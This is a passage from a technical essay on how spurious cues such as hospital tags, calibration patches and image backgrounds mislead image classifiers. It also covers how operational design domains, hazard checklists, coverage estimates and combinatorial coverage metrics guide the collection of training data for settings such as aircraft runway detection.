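The direction in which an X-ray was taken was another possible cue, but its link to the label reversed between the two datasets. Front-to-back X-rays made up 26% of the positive source and 40% of the negative source in the first dataset, but 58% and 5% in the second. A network that learned the link from one dataset would be misled by it on the other.

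The University of Washington's computing school, the Allen School (2021), quotes Janizek as explaining that the usual corrections for such associations fail when source and diagnosis match perfectly. Reweighting, for example, needs at least some positive cases from the source that supplied the negatives, and there are none. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) used more varied COVID-19 data and still found high accuracy on sources seen in training and poor accuracy on others.

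### Rulers, drains and colour patches

Medical staff add cues to images in the course of their work. Dermatologists lay a ruler beside a suspicious mole or mark it with ink. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows on later X-rays. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers for collapsed lung did worse on two large X-ray collections when the test left out images with drains.

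In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) measured how much a coloured calibration patch can impair skin cancer detection. In their images from ISIC, a public archive of skin photographs, 46% of the 19,298 benign lesions had such a patch beside them, but none of the 2,506 malignant lesions did. The researchers trained a VGG-16 network on these images, then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images without covering the lesions. The share of cancers the network detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Filling the same area with artificial skin had little effect, so the patch itself caused the drop.

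The held-out test overstated the network's performance for the same reason. The network correctly classified 75.0% of all benign lesions as benign, but only 53.7% of those without a patch.

Nauta and colleagues tried to repair the network by replacing every patch in the training images with artificial skin and retraining. Pasting patches beside cancers still reduced the share the retrained network detected, from 83.9% to 51.2%, probably because it had never seen a patch. Removing the patches from the training images had replaced a spurious cue with a coverage gap. Training images with patches beside both benign and malignant lesions would have addressed both problems.

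### Diseased leaves and eight background pixels

Models can learn shortcuts even from images with plain backgrounds. PlantVillage contains 54,305 photographs of single leaves, in 38 classes such as "tomato, late blight". Its makers photographed each leaf on a grey or black surface with the same camera. Networks regularly score above 98% on it. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) trained a simple classifier on only eight pixels from each picture, at the four corners and the middle of each side. The classifier was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. On handwritten digits, which have uniform backgrounds, eight pixels gave 11.7% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance.

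The background surface has no natural connection with plant disease, so Noyan attributes the result to differences in light and camera conditions between classes. These differences also affect the leaf, so cutting out the background would not remove them. To test this, Noyan trained classifiers on only the blurriness of each image. They reached 11.7% accuracy for whole images and 10.0% for leaves alone. This is weaker evidence than the eight-pixel result, because some classes are much larger than others, and always naming the largest would also beat the 2.6% expected from random guessing.

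Earlier researchers found that the accuracy of a network trained on PlantVillage fell from 99% to 31% on pictures from other websites, and they suggested a larger and more varied collection. But adding images can create new spurious cues. According to Noyan, one team that extended the collection to 58 classes had 18 classes with only field photographs and 28 with only laboratory photographs, so a network could separate those two sets of classes without using any information from the leaves.

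### Pretrained and multimodal models

Gwern argues that a modern network is unlikely to repeat the mistake in the tank story, because developers randomly brighten and darken their training images and usually start from a pretrained network that already responds to edges and shapes. This is plausible for overall brightness, but the pneumonia, COVID-19, skin and Waterbirds networks all learned spurious cues despite ImageNet pretraining. Gwern also doubts that spurious cues often ruin systems in actual use. The COVID-19 detectors are some evidence for this, since DeGrave believed that doctors had rarely or never used them to treat patients.

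Much broader training has not removed the problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that associate objects with the backgrounds they often appear against. According to the paper, most evaluations report only an overall score, which does not separate answers based on the object from those based on its surroundings.

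*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests 15 multimodal models for reliance on spurious cues. It draws on real questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered wrongly, apparently because of such cues. It sorts these errors into 124 types and tests each type with one real and ten artificial questions. The best model scored 37.1%. Because the questions came from one model's mistakes, this score does not indicate how often such errors occur in ordinary use, and newer models may do better. After further training on artificial examples, accuracy rose to 78.4%, including on types of cue absent from that training.

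Models that read text can pick up cues from the question. Asadi (2026) reports in *Mirage* that leading multimodal models scored very well on standard image tests when they received no images. One model ranked first on a chest X-ray benchmark this way. Scores fell markedly when the models were told there was no image and asked to guess. A developer who buys a multimodal model based on a benchmark can easily repeat this check by running the benchmark without the images.

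### Checking a collection plan against the labels

Most of these cues came from decisions about who would photograph what, where and with which equipment. A developer can look for them before taking any pictures by listing everything about the collection that could vary, writing down how often each value will occur with each label, and checking whether those frequencies differ between labels. The table shows this for an invented plan to photograph 2,000 skin lesions, half of them malignant.

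| Collection variable | Malignant | Benign | Accuracy from this variable alone | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at the hospital, not a local clinic | 100% | 0% | 100% | Photograph both kinds at both places |
| Ruler in view | 60% | 5% | 77.5% | Photograph every lesion with and without a ruler |
| Saved as a compressed file | 100% | 0% | 100% | Use the same settings for all files |
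| Patient over 60 | 70% | 30% | 70% | Record age; recruit more older patients with benign lesions |
| Taken in the morning | 52% | 49% | 51.5% | None |

If a and b are the shares in the two label columns, the best accuracy from that variable alone is (1 + |a − b|)/2 when both labels have equal weight, and 50% means no association. Equal weighting matters when one label is rare. Only 11.5% of the ISIC images used by Nauta and colleagues were malignant, so a rule that always answers "benign" is right 88.5% of the time. Knowing whether an image contains a patch cannot improve that figure, because "benign" is the best guess either way. Comparing the shares does show the association, since patches appear in 46% of benign images and 0% of malignant ones.

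Pairs of variables need the same treatment. Suppose one camera photographs malignant lesions in the morning and benign ones in the afternoon, and a second camera does the reverse. Neither the camera nor the time of day alone predicts the label, but together they determine it.

When a variable turns out to be associated with the label, the best remedy is usually to *cross* the two, so that every value of the variable occurs with every label in the same proportions. The equal-rates row in the experiment by Zech and colleagues is good evidence that this works. Holding the variable constant also removes the association, but only suits variables that will stay constant in deployment, such as file settings the developer controls. If every training photograph includes a ruler, the training set doesn't cover photographs without one.

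Randomising protects against variables that nobody thought to list. No one on Dietterich's project would have listed bubbles, but shuffling the vials would have spread each day's bubbles over many classes. Dietterich's advice is to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". The classes have to be mixed within each day. If the students had randomly assigned one class to each day, each day's bubbles would still have appeared in only one class.

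Some variables are beyond the developer's control. Cancer patients tend to be older, and very sick patients go to particular hospitals. The developer can discard images until the rates match, but this wastes a lot of data. Matching Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate to NIH's would mean keeping about 340 of its 14,515 pneumonia images. Developers usually lose less by looking for the missing combinations during collection, or at least recording the variable so that testers can separate the groups later.

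### Checking the first batch of images

A first batch of a few hundred labelled images allows more direct tests. The quickest, from Noyan, is to train a small classifier on the background alone and compare its accuracy with the share of the most common label. If the accuracy is clearly higher, the background carries information about the label. This test cannot find cues on the object itself, such as blur or colour cast, and a small classifier may miss subtle cues. It also does not show whether a network trained on whole images would use the cues it finds.

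The same approach works for predicting the site or camera. Networks recognised hospitals so easily that success is to be expected, and it matters mainly when the site is associated with the label. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for finding shortcuts in the embeddings of medical images.

A developer can mask the object in an image and check whether a trained network still classifies the image correctly. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) did this with 15 PlantVillage classes in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*. Their network scored 98.97% on whole pictures, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. They compare the last figure with a 6.7% chance rate, but always guessing the largest class would score about 15.5%. They had already trained the network on leaves with blank or random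 backgrounds and report no background-only score from before that training, so its effect on that score is unknown.

Masking is imperfect too. Molhi and colleagues selected the leaf by its colour, and its outline sometimes remained visible in the "background" picture. Such a mask could also miss discoloured parts of a diseased leaf. Conversely, masking can hide a network's reliance on the background, because a network that uses the background in normal pictures may still fail on a picture with a hole in it, which is unlike anything in ordinary training.

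Swapping avoids that last problem because the picture stays complete. The developer puts a cow on sand, or a colour patch beside a cancer, and checks whether the network's prediction changes. A change is the most direct evidence that the network uses the cue, provided there is a control, such as the random patches used by DeGrave and colleagues. Without a control, the network may be reacting to the pasted edges. The method can find only cues that someone thought to swap.

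Scoring each group separately requires no image editing, but it requires a record of the cue and enough images in every group. A test set with 200 cows would have only about ten on sand. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this shortage by building a test set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water, which they could do only because they were pasting the birds into the images. If a cue matches the label perfectly, as in the COVID-19 data, two of the four groups are empty and cannot be scored.

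Accuracy can also vary within a group that has a good overall score. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a retest of Waterbirds with a different mix of species in the rare group. One method that had done very well on the original test lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy.

Testing at a new site revealed that both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 networks relied on spurious cues, but it misses any cue that also holds at the new site. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at unfamiliar hospitals with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher. If more men than women tested positive at both the training site and the new one, a network could use sex as a shortcut, and doing so would raise its score on the outside test.

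### When context is legitimate evidence

Some spurious cues are worth keeping. Gwern argues that ink marks and rulers in skin photographs reflect a dermatologist's concern, which is real evidence of cancer, so a network that uses them may be more accurate in a clinic where doctors keep making them. DeGrave made a similar point about a network that infers a patient's age and rates older people as more likely to have COVID-19. This shortcut is "not wrong per se", but a doctor would not expect it, and one who had already allowed for the patient's age would count age twice.

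A cue is useful only if it will be present when the system has to answer and adds information the user lacks. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that detects collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them. Every hospital uses these drains, so the network might pass tests on images from many other hospitals. But a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department has no drain yet, and the network could miss the collapsed lung it is meant to detect. Ink markings on moles have a similar limitation. They are absent if the system is used before a doctor has examined the mole, and if the system is meant to give a second opinion, relying on the ink only repeats the doctor's opinion.

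If a cue will be available and useful in deployment, whether to keep it depends on how reliable it will be there. In the cow and camel example, the combined classifier always follows the background, so its accuracy equals r, the share of animals standing on their usual ground. Shape alone gives 90% accuracy, so keeping the background improves accuracy only if r is above 90%. If r is 80%, the classifier would be ten points more accurate without the background.

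The background lowers accuracy at 80% because the model learned to give it too much weight. With the right log-odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, the model would follow shape whenever the two cues conflict, and accuracy would return to 90%. A developer who knows the deployment rate and expects it to hold can therefore collect training images that match it. If the rate is unknown or varies from site to site, it is safer to show both animals equally often on both backgrounds, so that the background does not predict the animal.

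Overall accuracy may still be the wrong measure. A classifier that gives the background its original weight mislabels every cow on sand, while one that uses only shape mislabels one in ten. A farmer looking for cattle that have strayed onto a beach needs the second classifier, even if 95% of cows are on grass. Subject experts can often say beforehand which features a model should or should not use, and so which exceptions matter most.

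## Listing the deployment conditions before any image is taken

The check on the skin-lesion plan started from a list of everything that could vary during collection. A list of what will vary in deployment is harder to write because the developer has much less control over deployment conditions. Engineers in safety-critical industries write down the limits within which a system has to work and search systematically for circumstances that could make it fail.

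### Defining the operational design domain

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, which sets out the levels of driving automation. The standard defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

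A system can also meet conditions outside its ODD. ISO 34503, a later standard on specifying ODDs, uses the term *target operational domain* for the real-world conditions a system may encounter. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) write in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* that nobody can specify these conditions completely. Designers try to bring the ODD as close to these conditions as possible, and they must also ensure that the system switches off outside the ODD.

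EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers to define an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for the machine-learning component. A description that is detailed enough for a pilot is usually too coarse for choosing images. Cappi and colleagues give the example of a system that must work between −5°C and 40°C, in mist or bright sunshine. The developer must translate these conditions into image properties, such as ranges of brightness and contrast, and justify the translation. How often each value occurs may also depend on the airport, since Montreal and Toulouse have different weather.

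### A runway approach as six ranges

Cappi and colleagues worked through this process for a camera-based system that would help land an aircraft, which could matter if airlines one day fly with a single pilot. A camera in the nose photographs the ground, and a neural network draws a box around the runway. Later stages find the runway's four corners and calculate the aircraft's position from them. The images come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a dataset that combines computer-generated views with video of real landings.

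Aeronautical standards fix much of the geometry of a landing. The aircraft heads for an aiming point 300 metres beyond the threshold, the line that marks the start of the runway. Six numbers give the aircraft's position relative to that point and its orientation. The operational design domain (ODD) starts as the set of all positions and orientations for which each number falls within a given range. The researchers call this set the *generic landing approach cone*.

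| Parameter | What it describes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance along the ground to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (148 to 5,556 metres) |
| Vertical path angle | Steepness of the line down to the aiming point | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | Deviation to the left or right of the runway's centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | Direction of the nose relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
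| Pitch | Tilt of the nose | 8° down to level |
| Roll | Bank to either side | −10° to 10° |

The developer can convert these ranges into positions and sizes in the image. One matrix converts the position of a point on the runway into coordinates (X, Y, Z) centred on the camera, where Z is the distance straight ahead. A second matrix projects the point onto the image:

u = u₀ + fX/Z and v = v₀ + fY/Z

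Here (u, v) is the point's position in pixels, (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels.

If the image is 1,024 pixels square and covers 60° in each direction, then f = 512/tan(30°) ≈ 887. At the aiming point, a runway 45 metres wide is 887 × 45/5,556 ≈ 7 pixels wide from the far end of the cone and about 270 pixels wide from the near end. The network therefore has to handle a nearly fortyfold range of sizes.

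The runway's position in the image varies much less. The yaw and the lateral path angle can add up to 14°, which puts the aiming point at most 887 × tan(14°) ≈ 221 pixels to the left or right of the centre. The pitch and the vertical path angle keep it between about 90 pixels above the centre and 59 pixels below. Roll turns the picture around its centre and adds at most about 40 pixels at the top and bottom. A developer can calculate these limits before taking any images, so no training image needs an aiming point near the edge of the frame. Cappi and colleagues found the same pattern in LARD, where few runways had their centres near the top or bottom of the image, because pitch was limited and because users have to crop out a watermark.

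The researchers recommend adding *operational scenarios*, typical sequences taken from real traffic or from experts, because ranges alone do not describe how aircraft move. In a crosswind, for example, a pilot points the nose into the wind and straightens the aircraft just before touchdown, so yaw changes with distance from the runway.

### Listing the features a detector should use

Cappi and colleagues also put the features a detector should use into the written specification. They sort what a camera might see into four lists.

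*Primary concepts* are features a person needs to recognise a runway, such as its four-sided shape, clear edge and main markings. *Secondary concepts*, such as a control tower, parallel taxiways and dark tyre marks, support the decision, but a runway can lack them. *Tertiary concepts*, such as the colour of the surrounding vegetation or a nearby lake, should make no difference. *Quaternary concepts* are evidence that something is not a runway, such as the cars, road signs and central divider on a motorway, which has a similar outline.

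The visible concepts depend on distance. The "piano", a row of stripes just past the threshold, is a primary concept, but no detector can make it out on a runway 7 pixels wide. From several kilometres away, the detector has to rely on the runway's shape and perhaps on secondary concepts such as the rest of the airport. A runway and a stretch of motorway are hardest to tell apart at that distance, because their markings are invisible.

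The researchers propose using these lists later to check the trained network. If a saliency map or a similar method shows that the network relies on a tertiary concept, such as the colour of the grass, the developer has found a spurious cue and can change the training images. Reliance on tyre marks is acceptable only if the network still works on runways without them. The lists could also guide image collection by identifying tertiary concepts to vary independently of the runway, but they contain only what experts thought of.

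### Narrowing the domain to fit the data

After defining the approach cone, the researchers restricted the ODD twice more. They first limited it to runways with a piano, images showing the whole runway, and positions inside the approach cone of only one runway. The last condition simplified the network's task, because an object detector alone cannot determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on.

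The last restriction came from the software that generated the images. Labelling enough real photographs would have cost too much, so the team used Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. They judged these limits acceptable and narrowed the ODD to clear daylight. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary the weather and light, and considered the restriction obsolete.

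Narrowing the ODD removes a coverage gap from the specification, but planes still have to land in rain and at night. If the system is for clear daylight only, something has to detect when those conditions no longer hold, and someone has to take over the landing. Detection can also fail, as it did in the Tesla crashes. Cappi and colleagues require each restriction to go back to the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft system, who can reject it or change the design. This ensures the gap is written down before anyone relies on the system.

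Writing the conditions down also exposes contradictions. At the near end of the distance range, the aircraft is 148 metres from the aiming point, so it has already passed the threshold, which is 300 metres from that point. The start of the runway is then behind the camera, but the ODD requires the image to show the whole runway.

### Completeness and representativeness

Once the ODD is fixed, the developer sets *data quality requirements*, which are properties the dataset must have. Cappi and colleagues use four from the emerging aviation standards. The data sources must suit the purpose, and the labels must be accurate. The dataset must also be *complete*, meaning that it covers the ODD according to stated criteria, and *representative*, meaning that it covers the full range of every parameter and that each parameter's distribution matches a specified one.

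A dataset can be complete without being representative. If half of all approaches to an airport are in haze, a dataset with 2% hazy images may cover haze, but a plain average over the images will give haze far too little weight. Matching each parameter separately also does not guarantee that the dataset contains their combinations. Checking for those requires separate counting methods.

As evidence of completeness, the team showed that LARD's training images filled the approach cone and came from airports around the world, with grass, snow, dirt, cities, water and mountains near the runways. They also compared the training and test sets on the runway's position, the shape and size of its bounding box, and how much of the box it filled. The distributions were similar, but few images showed a runway filling much of the frame, so the detector could perform worse just before landing. In the real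 footage, runways tended to be towards the bottom right, apparently because of the cameras' positions in the cockpit.

Like any held-out test, the comparison depends on how well the test set represents the ODD, which the researchers assumed it did. They checked the training set against it, but the same generator had produced most of both sets, so agreement between them is weak evidence about real landings. They left for future work the question of whether the synthetic images were realistic enough.

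### What LARD 2.0 changed

Every airport in the first version of LARD had a single runway. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) reports that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. The new version covers 260 of the world's busiest airports and allows several runways in one image. Software labels each visible runway by checking the aircraft's position against that runway's approach cone.

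The new approach cone runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold, which removes the contradiction at the near end. Among the angles, only the lateral range is narrower, at ±3°, although the researchers describe the cone as tighter. The vertical path angle now runs from 1.8° to 5.2° and pitch from 15° down to 5° up, while yaw reaches ±24° for most of the approach. The permitted roll falls from ±30° to ±15° and then ±10° as the aircraft gets closer. EASA's guidance calls for ranges like the one for roll, where the limits on one parameter depend on the value of another.

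Bougacha and colleagues also tested detection just outside the domain. They defined an *Extended ODD* in which at least one parameter exceeds its normal limits but stays within twice those limits. They trained one detector to find only runways inside the ODD and another to find runways in both zones. The first still found 4,632 of the 8,178 Extended ODD runways in the test images, and the second found 7,808. On runways inside the ODD alone, average precision was 0.70 for the first detector and 0.63 for the second, mostly because the scoring counted its detections of Extended ODD runways as false alarms. Training slightly beyond the boundary helped the detector handle geometry just outside the ODD. The result may not extend to fog, which removes image information that a slightly steeper angle would preserve.

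The available data still shaped the domain. The team started with the 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite images, even though image quality does not affect how hard an airport is to land at. They also kept the restriction to good weather because some of the five image sources they wanted to compare could not show night or storms.

They drew positions uniformly at random within each part of the cone. This covers the edges well, but the average error over these images is not the error rate in service, because real approaches are not spread evenly across the cone. Uniform sampling helps to estimate R(c) in the formula Σ q(c)R(c), but it provides no information about the shares q(c). The generator also accepts recorded flight paths, which would be a better source for those shares.

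### Searching for hazards with guide words

An ODD records the conditions its writers thought of, and hazard analysis prompts experts to think of others. In a *hazard and operability analysis* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, experts divide a system into parts and list each part's parameters. They then combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", and ask what each combination could mean and whether it could cause harm.

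Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, applied the method to computer vision in general. They chose it over two other common techniques because it works even when people start out knowing little about the system. Fault tree analysis, one of the two, starts with a known accident and works back to its causes.

The model describes how information passes from the scene to the program's output. It has seven parts, or *locations*: light sources, the medium the light crosses, a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. A *visual hazard* is any circumstance in these locations that can cause the system to lose information. The parameters for the medium, usually air, are transparency, colour, texture, wave properties such as polarization, and particles.

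For example, applying the guide word "no" to an object's texture produces an entry for an object with no texture, such as a blank white wall. The wall looks the same everywhere, so a program trying to match points on it between two photographs cannot find reliable matches. Other guide words led to less obvious entries.

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The program takes the mirrored scene for a real one |
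| Several objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The program confuses one with another |
| Camera optics, aperture | Where else | Reflections inside the lens project the outline of the aperture | The program takes the outline for an object |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Details are too dark to match |

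The seven locations have 52 parameters in total, and pairing each parameter with each of the 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers covered each location, working separately before they compared results with other experts. After a year they had 947 entries, more than 884 because some combinations had several meanings, though others had none. For example, "close" and "remote" mean little for the camera's electronics.

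### Testing the checklist on stereo images

Zendel and colleagues tried the checklist on stereo vision, which estimates depth by matching points between images from two cameras. Six experts judged 552 of the entries irrelevant and 106 impossible to verify from existing images. They then searched three popular test datasets for at least one example of each of the remaining 289 relevant entries.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
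|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The experts found at most 167 different hazards across the three datasets, assuming that none appeared in more than one. At least 122 relevant hazards, or 42%, were therefore not found in any of them. Most of the hazards they found involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or occlusion. Many effects of the air, the sensor and multiple light sources were missing. Each hazard entry missing from the datasets also serves as an informal specification for a new test image.

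The experts outlined the hazards they found, and the researchers compared the error rates of six stereo algorithms inside the outlines with their error rates over whole images. A match counted as an error if it was off by more than two pixels. Every algorithm had a higher error rate inside the outlines on every dataset, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23, with an average of 1.6. Boxes of the same size at random positions had error rates similar to the whole images, so the effect was not due to measuring small areas.

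This is evidence that experts can use the checklist to identify places where a program will do badly, without running it. The evidence is weaker for KITTI, where the correct depths came from laser measurements that covered only 37% of the pixels in the outlined areas. Reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials are difficult for lasers as well as cameras.

All six algorithms matched images using hand-designed rules, whereas most current vision systems learn from data. A learned system should have similar trouble where a hazard destroys information, but it can also misclassify a clearly visible cow on sand. The checklist defines a hazard as a loss of information, which covers few such cases, so a developer also needs the table of collection variables and labels.

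The checklist also contains no frequencies. A reflection inside the lens and a dark street each get one entry, although dark streets may appear in half the deployment images. A dataset that covers 70% of the relevant hazards could still lack the few that cause most of the errors. The checklist is therefore more useful for finding candidate conditions than for ranking them, which requires q(c) and some estimate of R(c).

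### How much a list leaves out

Observers can estimate how often the conditions missing from a list occur, using the number of conditions they have seen exactly once. This method is called *Good–Turing estimation*, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

Let pₖ be the share of days on which condition k is the main one. The probability that n independent days all miss it is (1 − pₖ)ⁿ. The total share of days that belong to unseen conditions is therefore, on average,

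U = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ

The expected number of conditions seen exactly once is Σ npₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives almost the same sum as U, so a good estimate is

U ≈ N₁/n

where N₁ is the number of conditions seen once.

Suppose the roadside developers record the main condition on 200 independent days, and 12 conditions, such as hail or a swarm of insects on the lens, appear once each. Conditions not yet on the list then account for about 12/200 = 6% of days. This estimate is rough; if another five conditions appeared exactly twice, its 95% confidence interval would be about 1.5% to 10.5%.

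The developers can then bound the effect of conditions they have not thought of, as they did for snow. If such conditions occur on 6% of days and every day produces the same number of images, errors on those images contribute between 0 and 6 percentage points to the overall error rate.

The method assumes that the observed days are independent and that deployment days come from the same distribution. Two hundred consecutive days from one part of the year satisfy neither assumption. Drawing the days at random from several years and sites is better. Archived records make this easy, but it can't be done with a camera that hasn't been installed yet.

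The result also depends on how finely the observers divide conditions. If they record all bad weather as "bad weather", they will soon stop seeing anything new and U will fall to nearly zero, whereas recording each type of snow separately will produce more single sightings and a higher estimate. Observers also have to notice a condition to record it, and someone who never thinks of glare will not write it down even when it is present.

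If several conditions can occur on the same day, N₁/n estimates the average number of new conditions on the next day, and the probability of at least one new condition is no higher than that average.

The overlap between experts' lists can be used to estimate how many hazards they all missed. Suppose one expert lists 60 hazards, another independently lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second expert found half of the first expert's hazards. If the second expert also found half of all hazards, there are 50/0.5 = 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 are missing. In practice there are probably more, because experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The estimate only works if the experts write their lists before they talk to each other, as the contributors to CV-HAZOP did.

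### Archives, incident records and language models

Weather archives can help a developer list the conditions at a planned site and estimate how often each occurs. Many airports have years of regular reports on visibility, cloud, rain and snow, so a developer can count how often fog coincided with darkness near the site. But the nearest station may be in a different valley, and weather reports do not record spray from lorries or frost on a lens.

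Developers can calculate the sun's position from latitude, date and time, without archived records. At 50° north, the sun is less than 10° above the horizon for about 15% of daylight at midsummer and 39% at midwinter. A developer who knows which way each camera faces can work out when the sun will be in its view, unless cloud or buildings block it. This calculation would have identified the roadside cameras that face the setting sun without a site visit.

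Incident records list conditions that have already caused trouble, so they help rank a long list. The robotaxi cases of 2026 would add deep water on fast roads, thick smoke with no traffic cones in front of it, and flares and flashing lights at emergency scenes. The records are a poor guide to how often these conditions occur, because nobody files a report when a car passes through smoke safely. They also undercount conditions that companies have trouble identifying in their own data, as Tesla did with poor visibility.

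A developer can also get suggestions from a language model with little effort, by giving it the ODD and the guide words and asking for a meaning and a hazard for every combination. This work took the CV-HAZOP team a year. The suggestions are only candidates, since a model can produce plausible hazards that never occur at the site. It may also repeat hazards common in published lists and miss those peculiar to the site.

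To measure how well this works, the developer can take incidents that happened after the model's training data ends, give the model only the system's description, and count how many of the incidents' conditions it suggests. The developer has to fix the length of the list in advance, because a model allowed to suggest 10,000 conditions will include almost everything, and experts would then have to check them all. The test should also include experts with the same time limit, because a condition that everyone can name adds little to the list.

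### What the rules require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data behind high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, still requires datasets to reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. Article 10 does not specify how many images are needed or which conditions they must show.

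Developers have some incentive to collect images where they will use the system. Under *Recital 122*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, a provider that has trained and tested a system on data from the system's specific setting should be presumed to comply with the relevant data-governance measure. This presumption does not show that the system is accurate. For instance, archived eye photographs from Thailand came from the right country but did not show how many photographs nurses in a busy clinic would take in poor light.

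These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before they have to comply.

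For aircraft, the Act works through the EU's aviation regulation, which Article 108 of the Act amends. In response to the Act, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply this framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*).

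EASA's guidance is more specific than Article 10 about the order of work. Under the 2024 edition, a correct and complete ODD is a prerequisite for good datasets and the framework for selecting, collecting and preparing the data. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning in components that need either of the two highest levels of design assurance, because methods for meeting some of the guidance's objectives at those levels do not exist yet. A landing system that a single pilot depends on might well need one of those levels. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed new edition that extends the guidance to more autonomous systems, with comments open until 12 August.

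The runway researchers based their process on drafts of ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from the aviation bodies EUROCAE and SAE. The standard requires developers to characterise the ODD, derive data quality requirements from it and trace the links between the ODD and the dataset in both directions. This tracing reveals listed conditions that have no images and images that match no listed condition. The standard is still a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

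For road vehicles, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It covers safety requirements for datasets from specification and collection to maintenance. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues to meet an urgent need before there is enough agreement for a full international standard.

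## Measuring which combinations of conditions a dataset covers

Checking a dataset for each condition separately misses gaps in their combinations. For example, a dataset may include images taken in rain and images taken at night but none taken on rainy nights, when headlights reflect off wet tarmac and drops on the lens smear them. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of driving accidents that involved several conditions at once, such as a white truck against a bright sky.

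Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) reports that a series of studies found that one or two variables cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more. Testers can therefore find most faults by trying every pair of settings at least once, which takes far fewer tests than trying every full combination. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) adapts this kind of counting to compare machine learning datasets.

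### Counting pairs by hand

Suppose the roadside developers record three variables for each image: light (day or night), weather (dry or rain) and site (town or country). A *t-way combination* is a particular set of values for t of the variables, so "night, rain" is a two-way combination, or pair. Three variables with two values each have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible pairs. *Combinatorial coverage* is the share of the possible combinations that a dataset D contains:

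CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

Here Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations in the dataset, Uₜ is the set of all possible ones, and the bars mean the number of combinations in a set.

The developers plan to photograph dry days, rainy days and dry nights in town, and dry days in the country.

| Variables | Pairs in the plan | Missing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Light and weather | day–dry, day–rain, night–dry | night–rain |
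| Light and site | day–town, night–town, day–country | night–country |
| Weather and site | dry–town, rain–town, dry–country | rain–country |

The plan covers all six single values, 9 of the 12 pairs (75%) and 4 of the 8 three-way combinations (50%).

If the cameras will operate only on country roads, by day and night and in both kinds of weather, deployment contains eight pairs: all four of light and weather, two of light and site, and two of weather and site. *Set-difference coverage* is the share of the target's combinations that the source lacks:

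|Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

Tₜ and Sₜ are the sets of combinations in the target and the source, and the backslash means "without". Three of the eight deployment pairs are missing from the plan, so the result is 3/8 = 37.5%. Despite the name, a higher value means worse coverage. Swapping the source and target gives 44%, because four of the plan's nine pairs, all involving town, never occur in deployment.

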